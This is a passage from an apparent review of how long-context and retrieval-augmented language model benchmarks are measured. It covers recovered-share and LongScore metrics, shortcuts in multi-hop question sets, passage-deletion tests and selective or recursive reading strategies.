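A no-text baseline gives a floor for the score, but finding a ceiling requires giving the model just the relevant passages. Suppose two models each gain 30 points from the full text. With the relevant passages alone, the first would gain 40 points and the second 80. The first therefore gets 75% of the possible benefit from the full text, and the second only 37.5%. Better search could help the second model much more. The first would struggle even with perfect search, perhaps because it reasons badly about what it finds.

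Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models under Matched Evidence Conditions*, measures both ends of this scale. The model answers each question under four conditions:

- with no evidence, only the question
- with the full input
- with retrieved evidence, meaning a few passages that a search program picked from the full input
- with isolated evidence, meaning only the passages that annotators marked as necessary

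The questions, the model, the instructions on how to answer and the scoring stay the same throughout. Let S_no be the score with no evidence, S_oracle the score with isolated evidence, and S_c the score in the condition under study, either the full input or the retrieved passages. Then

Recovered share = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

A value of 1 means the model matched its performance with isolated evidence, and 0 means it did no better than with no evidence.

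A model might score 0.60 with the full input and 0.80 with isolated evidence. If it scores 0.10 without the text, the full input adds 0.50 and the isolated evidence adds 0.70, so the recovered share is 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71. If it scores 0.50 without the text, the share is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. The full-input score is the same in both cases, but in the second the full input adds only a third of what the isolated evidence adds.

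Xia proves that the recovered share doesn't change if we multiply all the scores by the same positive number or add the same number to each. The correction for guessing subtracts 1/m from each score and divides by a constant, so it doesn't change the recovered share, provided that the number of options is the same in every condition.

If S_oracle is no higher than S_no, the ratio is invalid because the isolated evidence gives no benefit to recover. This can happen because the model already knows the answers, or because the annotators marked too little of the text for the isolated passages to help. The ratio is also unstable when the two scores are close. If a model scores 0.78 with no evidence and 0.80 with isolated evidence, a full-input score of 0.76 gives a ratio of −1, and a score of 0.84 gives a ratio of 3.

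A share above 1 can be valid. For example, annotators may leave out a neighbouring sentence that explains a nickname, while the full input still contains it. In one of Xia's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.91 with isolated evidence and 0.98 with retrieved passages, a share of 1.08.

For the main results, Xia sorts the questions into groups by type, computes a share for each valid group, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1 before averaging. This keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it can also bias it. If a model's true share is 1, the average comes out too low, because groups that land above 1 by chance are cut back to 1 and groups that land below 1 are mostly left as they are. Near 0, the bias is upward. For Qwen2.5-14B on one test, the average of the group shares was 0.91, while the ratio of the averaged scores was 0.95.

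### What 18,000 answers showed

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B. Each model answered 900 questions under each of the four conditions. Two hundred questions were about synthetic texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The other 700 came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer. The table shows the range across the five models.

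| | Synthetic texts | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.00–0.02 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Full input | 0.51–0.73 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.47–0.63 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.85–1.00 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Isolated evidence | 0.90–1.00 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.73–0.80 |
| Recovered share, full input | 0.52–0.76 | 0.72–0.91 | 0.37–0.61 |
| Recovered share, retrieved passages | 0.84–1.00 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.22–0.38 |

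Without the text, the models had almost no success on the synthetic questions, whose answers they could not have learned in training. They did much better on HotpotQA, where Mistral-Small scored 0.35 without the text, nearly half of the 0.74 it scored with the text.

On the synthetic texts, three short passages retrieved by keyword search were more useful than the full input. The full input was more useful for the Wikipedia questions, where the search often missed a necessary passage. It found every necessary passage for 54% of the HotpotQA questions and 37% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. A low recovered share can therefore result from a failed search when the model is given retrieved passages, but not when it is given the full input, which contains all the evidence.

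On HotpotQA, the validity rule also excluded nine or ten of 38 groups for each of the first three models in the list, because isolated evidence did not raise the score in those groups. All the excluded groups contained comparison questions, which are easy to guess because they often name both candidates, and the models scored 0.70 to 0.78 in these groups without the text. The groups were also so small that one or two lucky guesses could make a group invalid. Qwen2.5-14B's nine invalid groups contained only 13 questions in total. When Xia increased the number of questions from 200 to 500, only three of 46 groups were invalid for that model. The recovered share describes only the questions on which evidence helps, so Xia reports the ordinary scores beside it.

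The synthetic result needs more caution. In a further experiment, Xia varied the length of the input and placed the evidence in each tenth of it in turn. The recovered share fell steeply as the input grew:

| Input length (tokens) | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B | Share of the input within its last 4,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
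| 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 32,000 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The last column is based only on the assumption that the models never received more than about the last 4,800 tokens, and it fits the results almost perfectly. Xia instead interprets the decline as a failure to use evidence in long inputs. The results by position also fit a cutoff at about 4,800 tokens. In the longest inputs, of 32,000 tokens, the last 4,800 cover the final tenth and half of the ninth. The models recovered almost nothing when the evidence was in the first eight tenths of these inputs, about half when it was in the ninth, and most or all when it was in the last.

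The software that ran the models may have cut off the beginning of the input, since three models from two developers would be unlikely to lose the same amount of text at every length on their own. This explanation is uncertain because Xia configured the software to accept 32,768 tokens and left the longest inputs out of the main comparison to avoid such cuts. A record of how many tokens each model received would settle it. If the software did cut the inputs, the recovered shares for the synthetic texts, which include inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, are weak evidence of how well the models use long text.

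None of this affects the method, but the findings are limited because Xia tested only small models and no leading commercial system.

### Comparing long inputs with short ones

Calculating the recovered share requires someone to mark the evidence for every question. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that compares a model's score on long inputs with its score on short ones, which doesn't require marked evidence.

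The benchmark has eight tasks, including question answering, summarization and finding a passage. Each input combines the article that a question is about with others of a similar kind, in shuffled order, to reach a given length. The same kind of task can therefore appear in an input of 2,000 tokens or 128,000. The question-answering tasks exclude questions that a model answers well without any text.

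A model's base ability is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. With S_l as its score at a longer length l,

LongScore = (S_l − base ability) / base ability

A LongScore of −20% means that the model loses a fifth of its short-input score. Yang and colleagues averaged it over five lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Base ability | Average score on longer inputs | Average LongScore |
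|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

Ranking models by their scores on long inputs gives the same order as ranking them by base ability, so it may mostly show which model is better at the tasks in general. LongScore puts Llama-3.1-8B first because its score drops the least as the input grows. But LongScore also ranks Llama-3.2-1B above the much larger Qwen2.5-14B, which scores twice as high on long inputs. The raw score on long inputs matters more for choosing a model to read long documents. LongScore is more useful to a developer testing whether a method for extending the context window has worked, since the models being compared may have started with very different abilities.

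LongScore doesn't subtract what a model can score without reading the text, a weakness the recovered share avoids. On a test with four options per question, one model might fall from 85% on short inputs to 55% on long ones, a LongScore of −35%. Another might fall from 35% to 25%, which gives −29% and a better rank. Yet the second model has dropped to chance and lost everything it got from the text, while the first is still 30 points above chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure becomes unreliable when base ability is low. Discarding questions that models can answer without the text reduces the problem but doesn't remove the effect of guessing.

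The two measures can also differ widely for the same model. Suppose the model that scored 0.60 with the full input and 0.80 with isolated evidence scores 0.75 on short inputs. Its LongScore is −20% whatever it scores without the text, while its recovered share is 0.71 or 0.33 depending on the no-text baseline. LongScore measures how much performance the model loses when irrelevant text surrounds the same kind of material, and the recovered share measures how much of the benefit of the evidence remains. Only the recovered share is easy to apply to a novel, because an annotator can mark the workshop scene and the fire as the evidence, whereas a 171,000-token book has no natural 4,000-token version.

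## Is one passage enough to answer a question that claims to need several?

The evidence-only condition supplies all the marked passages together, so it can't show whether a model needs every one of them. A multi-hop question is meant to require two or more facts, called hops, from different passages. Question writers often leave a hop that a model can skip, because whether a hop is necessary depends on the rest of the text as well as the wording of the question.

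Suppose a benchmark includes this question about the novel: "What machine injured the man who burned the ledgers?" Answering it is meant to require connecting the short finger in chapter 30 to Pell in chapter 2, and then Pell to the printing press. But if the press is the only machine in the book that injures anyone, chapter 2 is enough. A model that has never seen chapter 30, or that misidentifies the man as Garrow, will still answer correctly.

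### HotpotQA and the only animal in the text

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can answer many HotpotQA questions from one paragraph, although the questions are meant to require several. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. One paragraph links the reserve to the bonobo, and another gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. The model receives these two paragraphs and eight distractors, which a search program chose because they share words with the question. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the former name without reading about the reserve.

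Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read each question's ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and estimated how likely each paragraph was to contain no answer. It took its final answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model scored 67.1 F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the best published system at the time scored 69.8, though on a different set of questions. Even when the model saw only five words of each question, starting from the question word, it scored 52.1.

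People could also skip a reasoning step. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, graduate students scored 87.4 when given all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 when one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs was missing.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these linking questions by hand. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Another 26 contained conditions that nobody needed to check. One was which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary. Eight questions needed just one sentence, and four had faulty answers.

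A longer text may fix weak distractors, since a whole encyclopedia describes many animals, but it can't fix superfluous conditions in a question. Length alone doesn't guarantee good distractors either. The single-paragraph model still scored 53.1 when it had to find the answer among 500 retrieved paragraphs and the two necessary ones.

Choosing harder distractors didn't solve the problem either. Min and colleagues picked the distractor paragraphs that their model rated most likely to contain the answer, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on questions with such distractors, it scored 60.1, still without combining any paragraphs. The drop therefore came mostly from the distractors being unfamiliar, and most of the questions still did not need both paragraphs.

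### Building questions from steps that depend on each other

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent skipped hops by building questions from pairs of existing single-hop questions in which the answer to one appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. The two questions combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

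Trivedi and colleagues wanted questions that a model is less likely to answer correctly by skipping hops than by completing them all. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, and the hops are independent, it gets all k hops right with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four hops, that is about 66%. If the model can answer the last question 70% of the time without the earlier answers, it does better by skipping them.

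Their filter tested each pair with two copies of Longformer, a transformer designed for longer inputs:

- The models tried the first question without its paragraph. If they usually succeeded, the filter rejected it.
- They tried the second question with the linking name blanked out, as in "Who succeeded ____?", and with the right paragraph among ten. If they could still find the answer, the filter rejected that question too.

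About 75% of the first questions passed, but only 27% of the second ones did. Crowd workers then turned the surviving combinations into 24,814 natural questions of two to four hops. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors among them answer other questions in the collection. A single-paragraph model scored 32.0 with these distractors and would have scored 41.7 with distractors drawn from all of Wikipedia.

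A single-paragraph model scored 64.8 on HotpotQA. Most of the difference from its MuSiQue score seems to come from MuSiQue's filter, since this kind of model scored 59.2 on a version built without it. On that version, a model that read all the paragraphs scored 60.6, only 1.4 points higher. With the filter, the full-text model scored 42.3, about ten points ahead of the single-paragraph model. The filter therefore made the other paragraphs matter more, but it also made the questions harder for both models.

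A stricter version of the dataset pairs every question with an unanswerable copy. The wording is the same, but the answer to one of the hops no longer appears in any paragraph. A model scores zero on the pair if it misjudges whether either question is answerable. If the missing fact was in a paragraph that the single-paragraph model never uses, that model can't distinguish the two questions. Its score on the test questions fell from 35.7 on the original version to 2.3 on the stricter one, while the best full-text model's score fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

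### Deleting one passage at a time

A filter can only remove shortcuts that its own models can find. When Trivedi and colleagues trained the filter models on the finished dataset and applied the filter again, 21% of the second questions failed it. Models have since improved enormously and contain far more knowledge about the world.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the protection remains. They asked three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) each question with its full text, then again with each necessary passage deleted, one at a time. For each question that a model had answered correctly with the full text, they calculated the share of deletions that stopped it from giving the right answer. The average of these shares is the behavioral necessity rate. If one of two deletions matters for one question and all four matter for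 another, the rate is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%.

As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text that the question didn't need. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Dataset | Accuracy with full text | Unnecessary text deleted | One necessary passage deleted | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
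| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |

So even on MuSiQue, models still answered correctly after nearly three quarters of the deletions. MuSiQue is still better than HotpotQA in this respect, but neither benchmark shows that a current model combines the passages. The deletions don't show how the models reached the answer instead. A model may have learned in training who succeeded Sam Nujoma, or another paragraph may point to the answer.

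Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the people and places with invented ones, split some facts into two statements that the model must combine, and added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 69–84% of the questions correctly when given the full text. In a test on 73 of the questions, the new names and rewritten evidence raised the rate from 23% to 58%, and adding the chains that lead to wrong answers raised it to 91%. Some of this sensitivity to deletions is general fragility, since 7–10% of correct answers on the rebuilt questions also disappeared when the researchers deleted unnecessary text.

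They used the same approach to build 216 questions on documents from LongBench v2, with inputs of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The necessity rate was 96–98%, but each rate rests on fewer than 90 questions because the three models had answered only 27–41% correctly. The new questions also separated models much more clearly. In the same multiple-choice format, the best and worst of 16 models were 59.2 points apart on the new questions, compared with 13.9 on the original ones.

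One strength of this work is that its questions were not selected using the deletion results. If designers keep only questions that pass a noisy deletion test and then report how many pass, the pass rate will be inflated. The disadvantage is that the evidence consists of invented facts inserted into unrelated documents, as in a needle test.

### Removing evidence in stages

A deletion test is harder to apply when the answer is a plan or a summary, because missing evidence may make the answer worse without making it wrong. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) faces this problem with questions about a user's past conversations with an AI assistant. One question asks for a record of all the exercises, sets and repetitions in the user's knee rehabilitation so far. The evidence for an answer is typically spread over three to six conversations.

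Before hiding these conversations among dozens of others, they filtered the questions as follows:

1. A model, Qwen3-235B, answers the question with all the evidence conversations.
2. The program removes a random group of them, and the model answers again.
3. The program removes another random group, so that about half the evidence is gone, and the model answers a third time.
4. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each compare the first answer with the second and the second with the third. The question stays only if both judges find that the answer got worse both times.

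This test requires four matching verdicts, but passing it reveals little about each conversation. Suppose there are six conversations, A to F, and the program removes A and B, then C. If the question passes, losing A and B together made the answer worse, and so did losing C. But A alone might be useless, and nobody has tested D, E or F. A pass therefore guarantees at most that two of the six conversations contributed something. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one removal path per question and that some of the evidence may be unnecessary.

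Some questions will also pass by luck. If the removed conversations made no difference and each verdict were a coin toss, one question in 16 would pass. If the two judges always agreed, one in four would. The designers generated ten candidate questions for each set of conversations, so these lucky passes could add up.

The filter also favours questions whose answers lose detail when a conversation is missing, which disadvantages systems that compress conversations into short notes. Mem0, one such system, retained 17% of the reference score, compared with 59% for a simple search over the original conversations. Qing and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to lost detail but note this selection effect. The model that answered the questions during filtering also wrote the answers for every system in the main comparison, and the same two judges graded them. Results with a different answering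 model and different judges would show how much the ranking depends on these choices.

### Measuring how much one chunk contributes

A filter can also use the model's loss on the right answer instead of asking judges. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, did this to choose training questions for a method that rewards models for collecting evidence. Let ℓ(E) be the average loss on the tokens of the correct answer when a model sees the question and evidence E, and let ℓ(∅) be the loss when it sees only the question. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the value of the evidence is

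V(E) = (ℓ(∅) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(∅)

If the loss is 2.0 nats with no evidence and 0.5 with all of it, the full evidence has a value of 0.75. The filter discards a question if any single chunk has more than 80% of that value, or 0.60 here. A chunk that lowers the loss to 0.7 has a value of 0.65, so the filter discards the question.

This gives a clear numerical rule, but it can discard questions that need both passages. Suppose the answer "Pell" is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 5% with no evidence. The workshop scene mentions two injured men, so the probability rises to 50%. With both scenes, it reaches 85%. The workshop scene's share of the total value is

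log(0.50 / 0.05) / log(0.85 / 0.05) = 0.81

The filter would discard the question, even though the workshop scene alone only narrows the answer to Pell or Garrow. This is because narrowing many names to two counts for more on a logarithmic scale than picking the right one of the two.

The rule can also err in the other direction. It checks chunks one at a time, so it would keep a question with five marked chunks even if two of them were enough. The model that measures the loss has only 4 billion parameters and may not use a shortcut that a stronger model would. These errors matter less in training data than in a benchmark, where each one affects the reported score.

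### Evidence trails in natural documents

In *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to write questions that need several passages, without inserting anything into the text. Their benchmark has 481 questions on 214 documents, mostly technical accident reports and novels in English, with some Chinese literature. They divided each document into sections and used models and simple rules to extract events, people and the relations between them. They then searched the resulting network of facts for trails of connected clues, and wrote a question only after finding a trail.

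One question asks the model to compare two episodes in a novel of about 950,000 tokens. In both, missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. In the first, an aunt burns the letters that would have cleared Jack. In the second, Mamie returns with a child and can't prove she is married until her husband reappears with the certificate. The clues to the first episode appear about 9% of the way through the book and the clues to the second at about 80%, so some 670,000 tokens separate them.

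The researchers ran several checks meant to ensure that every clue matters. They removed each clue in turn and rejected the question if the remaining clues still determined the answer. They also tested each clue by itself and looked for direct statements that would let a model skip some of the clues. To detect memorised answers, they asked strong models the questions without the document, which eliminated 38% of all candidates. They confirmed that strong models could answer from the clues alone, and people reviewed the questions by hand. Of the 3,506 candidate questions, 13.7% passed.

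Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 75.3%. Across the three kinds of documents, its scores ranged from 72.5% on Chinese literature to 77.7% on technical reports. Scores varied more by question type. The table's last column averages the published results for the six best systems over all lengths up to a million tokens.

| What the question asks for | All 18 systems | Six best systems |
|---|---|---|
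| Someone or something that meets several conditions | 70% | 85% |
| A comparison of two cases | 61% | 77% |
| The outcome of a chain of steps | 53–54% | 70% |
| The best explanation of an observation | 53–54% | 69% |
| The true order of events | 53–54% | 68% |
| The causes of an outcome | 53–54% | 68% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 49% | 64% |

One question in the hardest category asks what would have been different if a company had used its own safety procedure before converting a tank to hold spent acid. To answer, a model must find out what happened, identify what the procedure would have changed and follow only the consequences of that change. Chen and colleagues suggest that these questions are hard because the model must keep the real and imagined sequences of events apart.

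Scores in the easiest category may be high partly because some questions include unnecessary conditions. One question asks which character owns a printing press, plays the violin and is a fifteen-year-old boy with a pale, ascetic look. All three conditions are necessary only if, for each pair of them, another character in the book meets both, and few novels have such a set of characters. Removing each clue in turn should have exposed any unnecessary condition, so either this book is unusual or the check was less strict than described.

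The judges also give partial credit. On the question about Jack and Mamie, GPT-5.1 got 46% after finding parts of Jack's story and missing most of Mamie's. A model could therefore get a substantial score by reading one passage per question, even if every question needs several for full marks. Gemini's average of 75.3% doesn't mean it answered three quarters of the questions completely.

### When the document repeats itself

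Natural documents often repeat information. An accident report may describe a faulty valve in its summary, its timeline and its findings. If annotators mark only the timeline, deleting it will not affect the answer, and the question will seem not to need that fact. WildTrace's deletion check tests whether the remaining clues in the trail determine the answer, so it could miss a repetition elsewhere in the document.

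Tao and colleagues tested for repetition without relying on marked evidence. They took 100 questions from LongBench v2 and ran three trials, each deleting a continuous fifth of the text at a random position. If each question depended on a single place in the text, about 51% (0.8³) of the correct answers should stay correct in all three trials. Lucky guesses among four options would raise this to a little over 60%. If each question needed two places far apart, only about 22% should stay correct, not counting lucky guesses. The actual figure was 75–82%, and average accuracy fell by less than three points. Memory could explain some of this, and so could repetition. On Loong, a benchmark of questions about several documents, the same deletions lowered scores by 17–22 points.

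Deleting every copy of a fact would make the test fairer. For the unanswerable versions of MuSiQue's questions, a program can exclude any paragraph that contains the missing answer, because the answers are short and the paragraphs are interchangeable. This is harder in a novel, where a passage can imply a fact without stating it. If the fact were that a character named Pell is missing a finger, a search for "finger" would miss a remark in chapter 19 that Pell's left glove never fits properly.

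## Does a long input have to be read all at once?

A designer can also leave the text intact and limit how much of it the model sees at a time. The model might search the text, open selected pages of a file, or read from start to finish while keeping short notes. If it scores as well this way as it does with the whole text in its context, the benchmark doesn't require a long context, though its questions may still require distant evidence.

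To answer the question about the burned ledgers, a model with room for only a few pages could search the novel for "ledgers", find the fire in chapter 30, notice the short finger, search for "finger" and arrive at the workshop scene in chapter 2. It could then read the two distant scenes together. A model that reads in order and keeps notes would find this harder, because when it reaches chapter 2, it has no reason to write down who lost a fingertip, even if it already knows the question.

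### Seven benchmarks with a small context

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on seven benchmarks. Three use real documents: LongBench v2, Loong and AA-LCR, which has 100 questions on sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. The other four are largely synthetic: a needle test, RULER, Counting-Stars and BABILong. Counting-Stars scatters 32 numbers through a text, and BABILong hides short statements in books and asks questions that often require combining them.

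In the baseline, the model was supposed to receive the whole text in its prompt. In the small-context version, the text was in files that the model could search with standard tools such as grep, which lists the lines containing a given word. It could also open passages of up to 8,000 characters. Its instructions were to read only what it needed. When the conversation neared a set limit, the model wrote a recap of its findings, their locations and its next steps. It then started a new conversation with only the task and the recap, but could still open the files.

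The table shows results with a limit of 16,000 tokens, or 48,000 for the needle test.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, selective reading | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Loong | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle test | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
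| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (exact match) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Across all the limits tested, the change from the baseline ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT. The models rarely needed their notes, with a median of zero or one recap per question on every benchmark.

On LongBench v2 and Loong, too, Opus read hardly any more text when the documents were longer, apart from some outliers. The search tool scanned whole files, but only the matching lines and the passages the model opened entered its context.

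### How fair were the baselines?

Some of the largest gains probably arise because the baselines never received the whole text. RULER's inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, both longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. BABILong's 550 questions had texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens. If the questions were spread evenly over five lengths, each roughly double the last, the texts would total more than 200 million tokens, but each baseline used only about 70 million. GPT 5.6 Sol's 80% on the needle test is also suspicious, because OpenAI had reported perfect recall for the much older GPT-4.1 on texts twice as long.

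The problem with the LongBench v2 baseline is different. GPT 5.6 Sol probably read selectively too, while keeping its whole conversation in context. It took in only about 18,000 new tokens per question, and its logs contain many repeated tokens, which is typical of a model working in steps. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues, 2026) used about 383,000 tokens per question, including the model's notes, to take one model through the same texts in full.

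Loong gives a cleaner comparison because its baselines received about 170,000 tokens per question. But the baselines wrote fewer than 200 tokens per answer on average, while the selective readers wrote more than 3,000. The selective readers' extra reasoning could explain their gain. In *LongBench Pro*, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason before answering raised its score from 56.1 to 69.9.

These results are therefore weak evidence that a small context helps, but fairly good evidence that it does little harm on Loong and AA-LCR. Artificial Analysis (2025) said when it released AA-LCR that the benchmark requires models to read 100,000 tokens, but GPT 5.6 Sol scored 83% on it with at most 16,000 tokens in context at a time.

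### How soon answers settle

Alyobi and colleagues measured how much of a text a model needs to read before its answer stops changing. Their models read in chunks of 24,000 characters and kept notes of up to 6,000 characters. After each chunk, each model answered from its notes. It stopped reading once it gave one option a probability of at least 99.5% and its recent answers had barely changed.

On LongBench v2, Qwen3.5-397B scored 54.1% with this rule and 53.5% when it read the whole input, a difference of three questions. The rule halved its token use. Kimi K2.5 also kept its score, but the rule cut its token use by only 3% because its confidence rarely reached the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 92% cut its token use by 49% without hurting the score, but the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the results.

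Stopping the models at a random point, on average about halfway through the text, reveals more about the benchmark. Qwen3.5 fell to 47.4% and Kimi fell from 51.7% to 48.1%. If guessing scores 25%, Qwen3.5 kept 79% of its margin over chance and Kimi kept 87%. On a needle test, random stopping lowered each model's score by about 32 points. Many LongBench v2 answers evidently don't depend on one place in the text, which fits the earlier finding that removing a random fifth of it had little effect. The evidence may come early or occur more than once, or the model may not need it.

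### What notes lose

Belcak and colleagues also tested recaps on six benchmarks where the context grows as the model works on tasks such as fixing software or looking up articles. With limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. But many of these tasks were not very long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the median conversation without recaps was 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT, so the looser limits often made no difference.

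They also ran a much stricter test on two of the benchmarks, in which the model wrote a recap after every action and the median peak context was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus's score went from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT's from 84.4% to 82.4%.

The most consistent losses were on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Both models did worse at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Qwen 3 Coder Next lost far more on SWE-bench Verified, falling from 53.0% to 3.6% under the tightest limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between recaps. A model can therefore fail this control because it manages its notes badly, even if the task doesn't need a long context.

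Some tasks are impossible with notes alone. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a model that watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report the result of any one of them. After n tosses there are 2ⁿ possible sequences, but notes of b bits can take only 2ᵇ forms. If n is greater than b, at least two sequences must lead to the same notes. When asked about a toss where those sequences differ, the model will be wrong for one of them. Reporting the number of heads is much easier if the model knows the question in advance, because it only needs to keep a running total.

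Their solution is to save every result in a file that the model can search. The model can then look up any toss, even if its context is small. So the coin tosses show that notes can't replace the full record, but not that the record has to be in the model's context.

### Search or understanding?

One interpretation of these results is that the benchmarks measure search rather than long-range understanding. Another is that finding distant evidence and combining it piece by piece is a form of long-range understanding.

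The recorded runs give some support to both. One Loong question asks how three papers cite one another. The model searched two of them for the name of the third, found it in a reference list, and opened the beginning of that file to check which paper it was. The answer should change if someone edits the reference list, so by the working definition it depends on distant text. But the model found the answer mostly by matching a name, and the needle tests were even easier.

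Tasks that need most of the text can help distinguish the two interpretations. Reading in pieces should fail on these tasks if it is only a form of search, but if it is a general alternative to a long context, it should work as long as the model reads all the text.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such tasks. In the synthetic part, the input is a long list of short items, such as text messages, with dates and user numbers. The model might have to say which category is most common, or whether one became more common after a certain date. The items aren't labeled by category, so the model must classify nearly every one and add up the results. The other part uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many spells they cast.

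Most models scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens of input. Adding the correct labels to the text raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so classification was not the main difficulty. But some low scores had little to do with reading, because with 256,000 tokens of synthetic input, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of reasoning tokens on 64%.

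On the transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower when it was limited to five steps of keyword search and programming than when it had the full transcript in view. With two transcripts, it scored 18 points lower. We would expect this if selective reading works only when a few passages matter.

But a model can also divide up a text without searching it. Bertsch and colleagues concede that a system could solve the synthetic part by classifying one item at a time and letting a program count the labels. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested a more general version of this idea. The main model sees only basic information about the text, such as its length. It writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends them to other model calls and combines the answers.

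On 50 Oolong tasks of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44 with the full input, 46 with running summaries and 56–58 with this recursive method. The recursive method's lead amounts to about six tasks, so some of it could be luck. Its lead was much larger on 20 tasks that required listing matching pairs of entries, where it scored 58–76 and the other two methods each scored 0.1. These inputs were only 32,000 tokens long and fitted easily in GPT-5's context window, so the difficulty came from the amount of work rather than the length of the text.

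A newer comparison separates the two kinds of piecewise reading more clearly. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, gave Qwen3.8-27B the same tasks as full input, as files to explore, and through the recursive method:

| Benchmark | Approximate input (tokens) | Full input | File-reading agent | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
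| LooGLE v2 | 675,000 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| LongReason | 118,000 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Oolong transcripts | 175,000 | 20.7 | 16.8 | 33.3 |
| CTC-Bench | 32,000–1 million | 7.9 | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| ExpertLongBench | 31,000 | 58.2 | 38.2 | 53.1 |

Exploring files worked well on LooGLE v2 and LongReason but poorly on Oolong and CTC-Bench, whose tasks include finding outliers and contradictions in large collections. The recursive method scored higher than reading the full input at once on all four. Reading in pieces can therefore help with tasks other than search, although 33.3 is still a low score, and further training raised it only to 49.5.

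Giving the model the full input worked best on ExpertLongBench, which has the shortest inputs. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) likewise found that the recursive method often did worse than the model alone on LongBench v2 and Oolong inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens.

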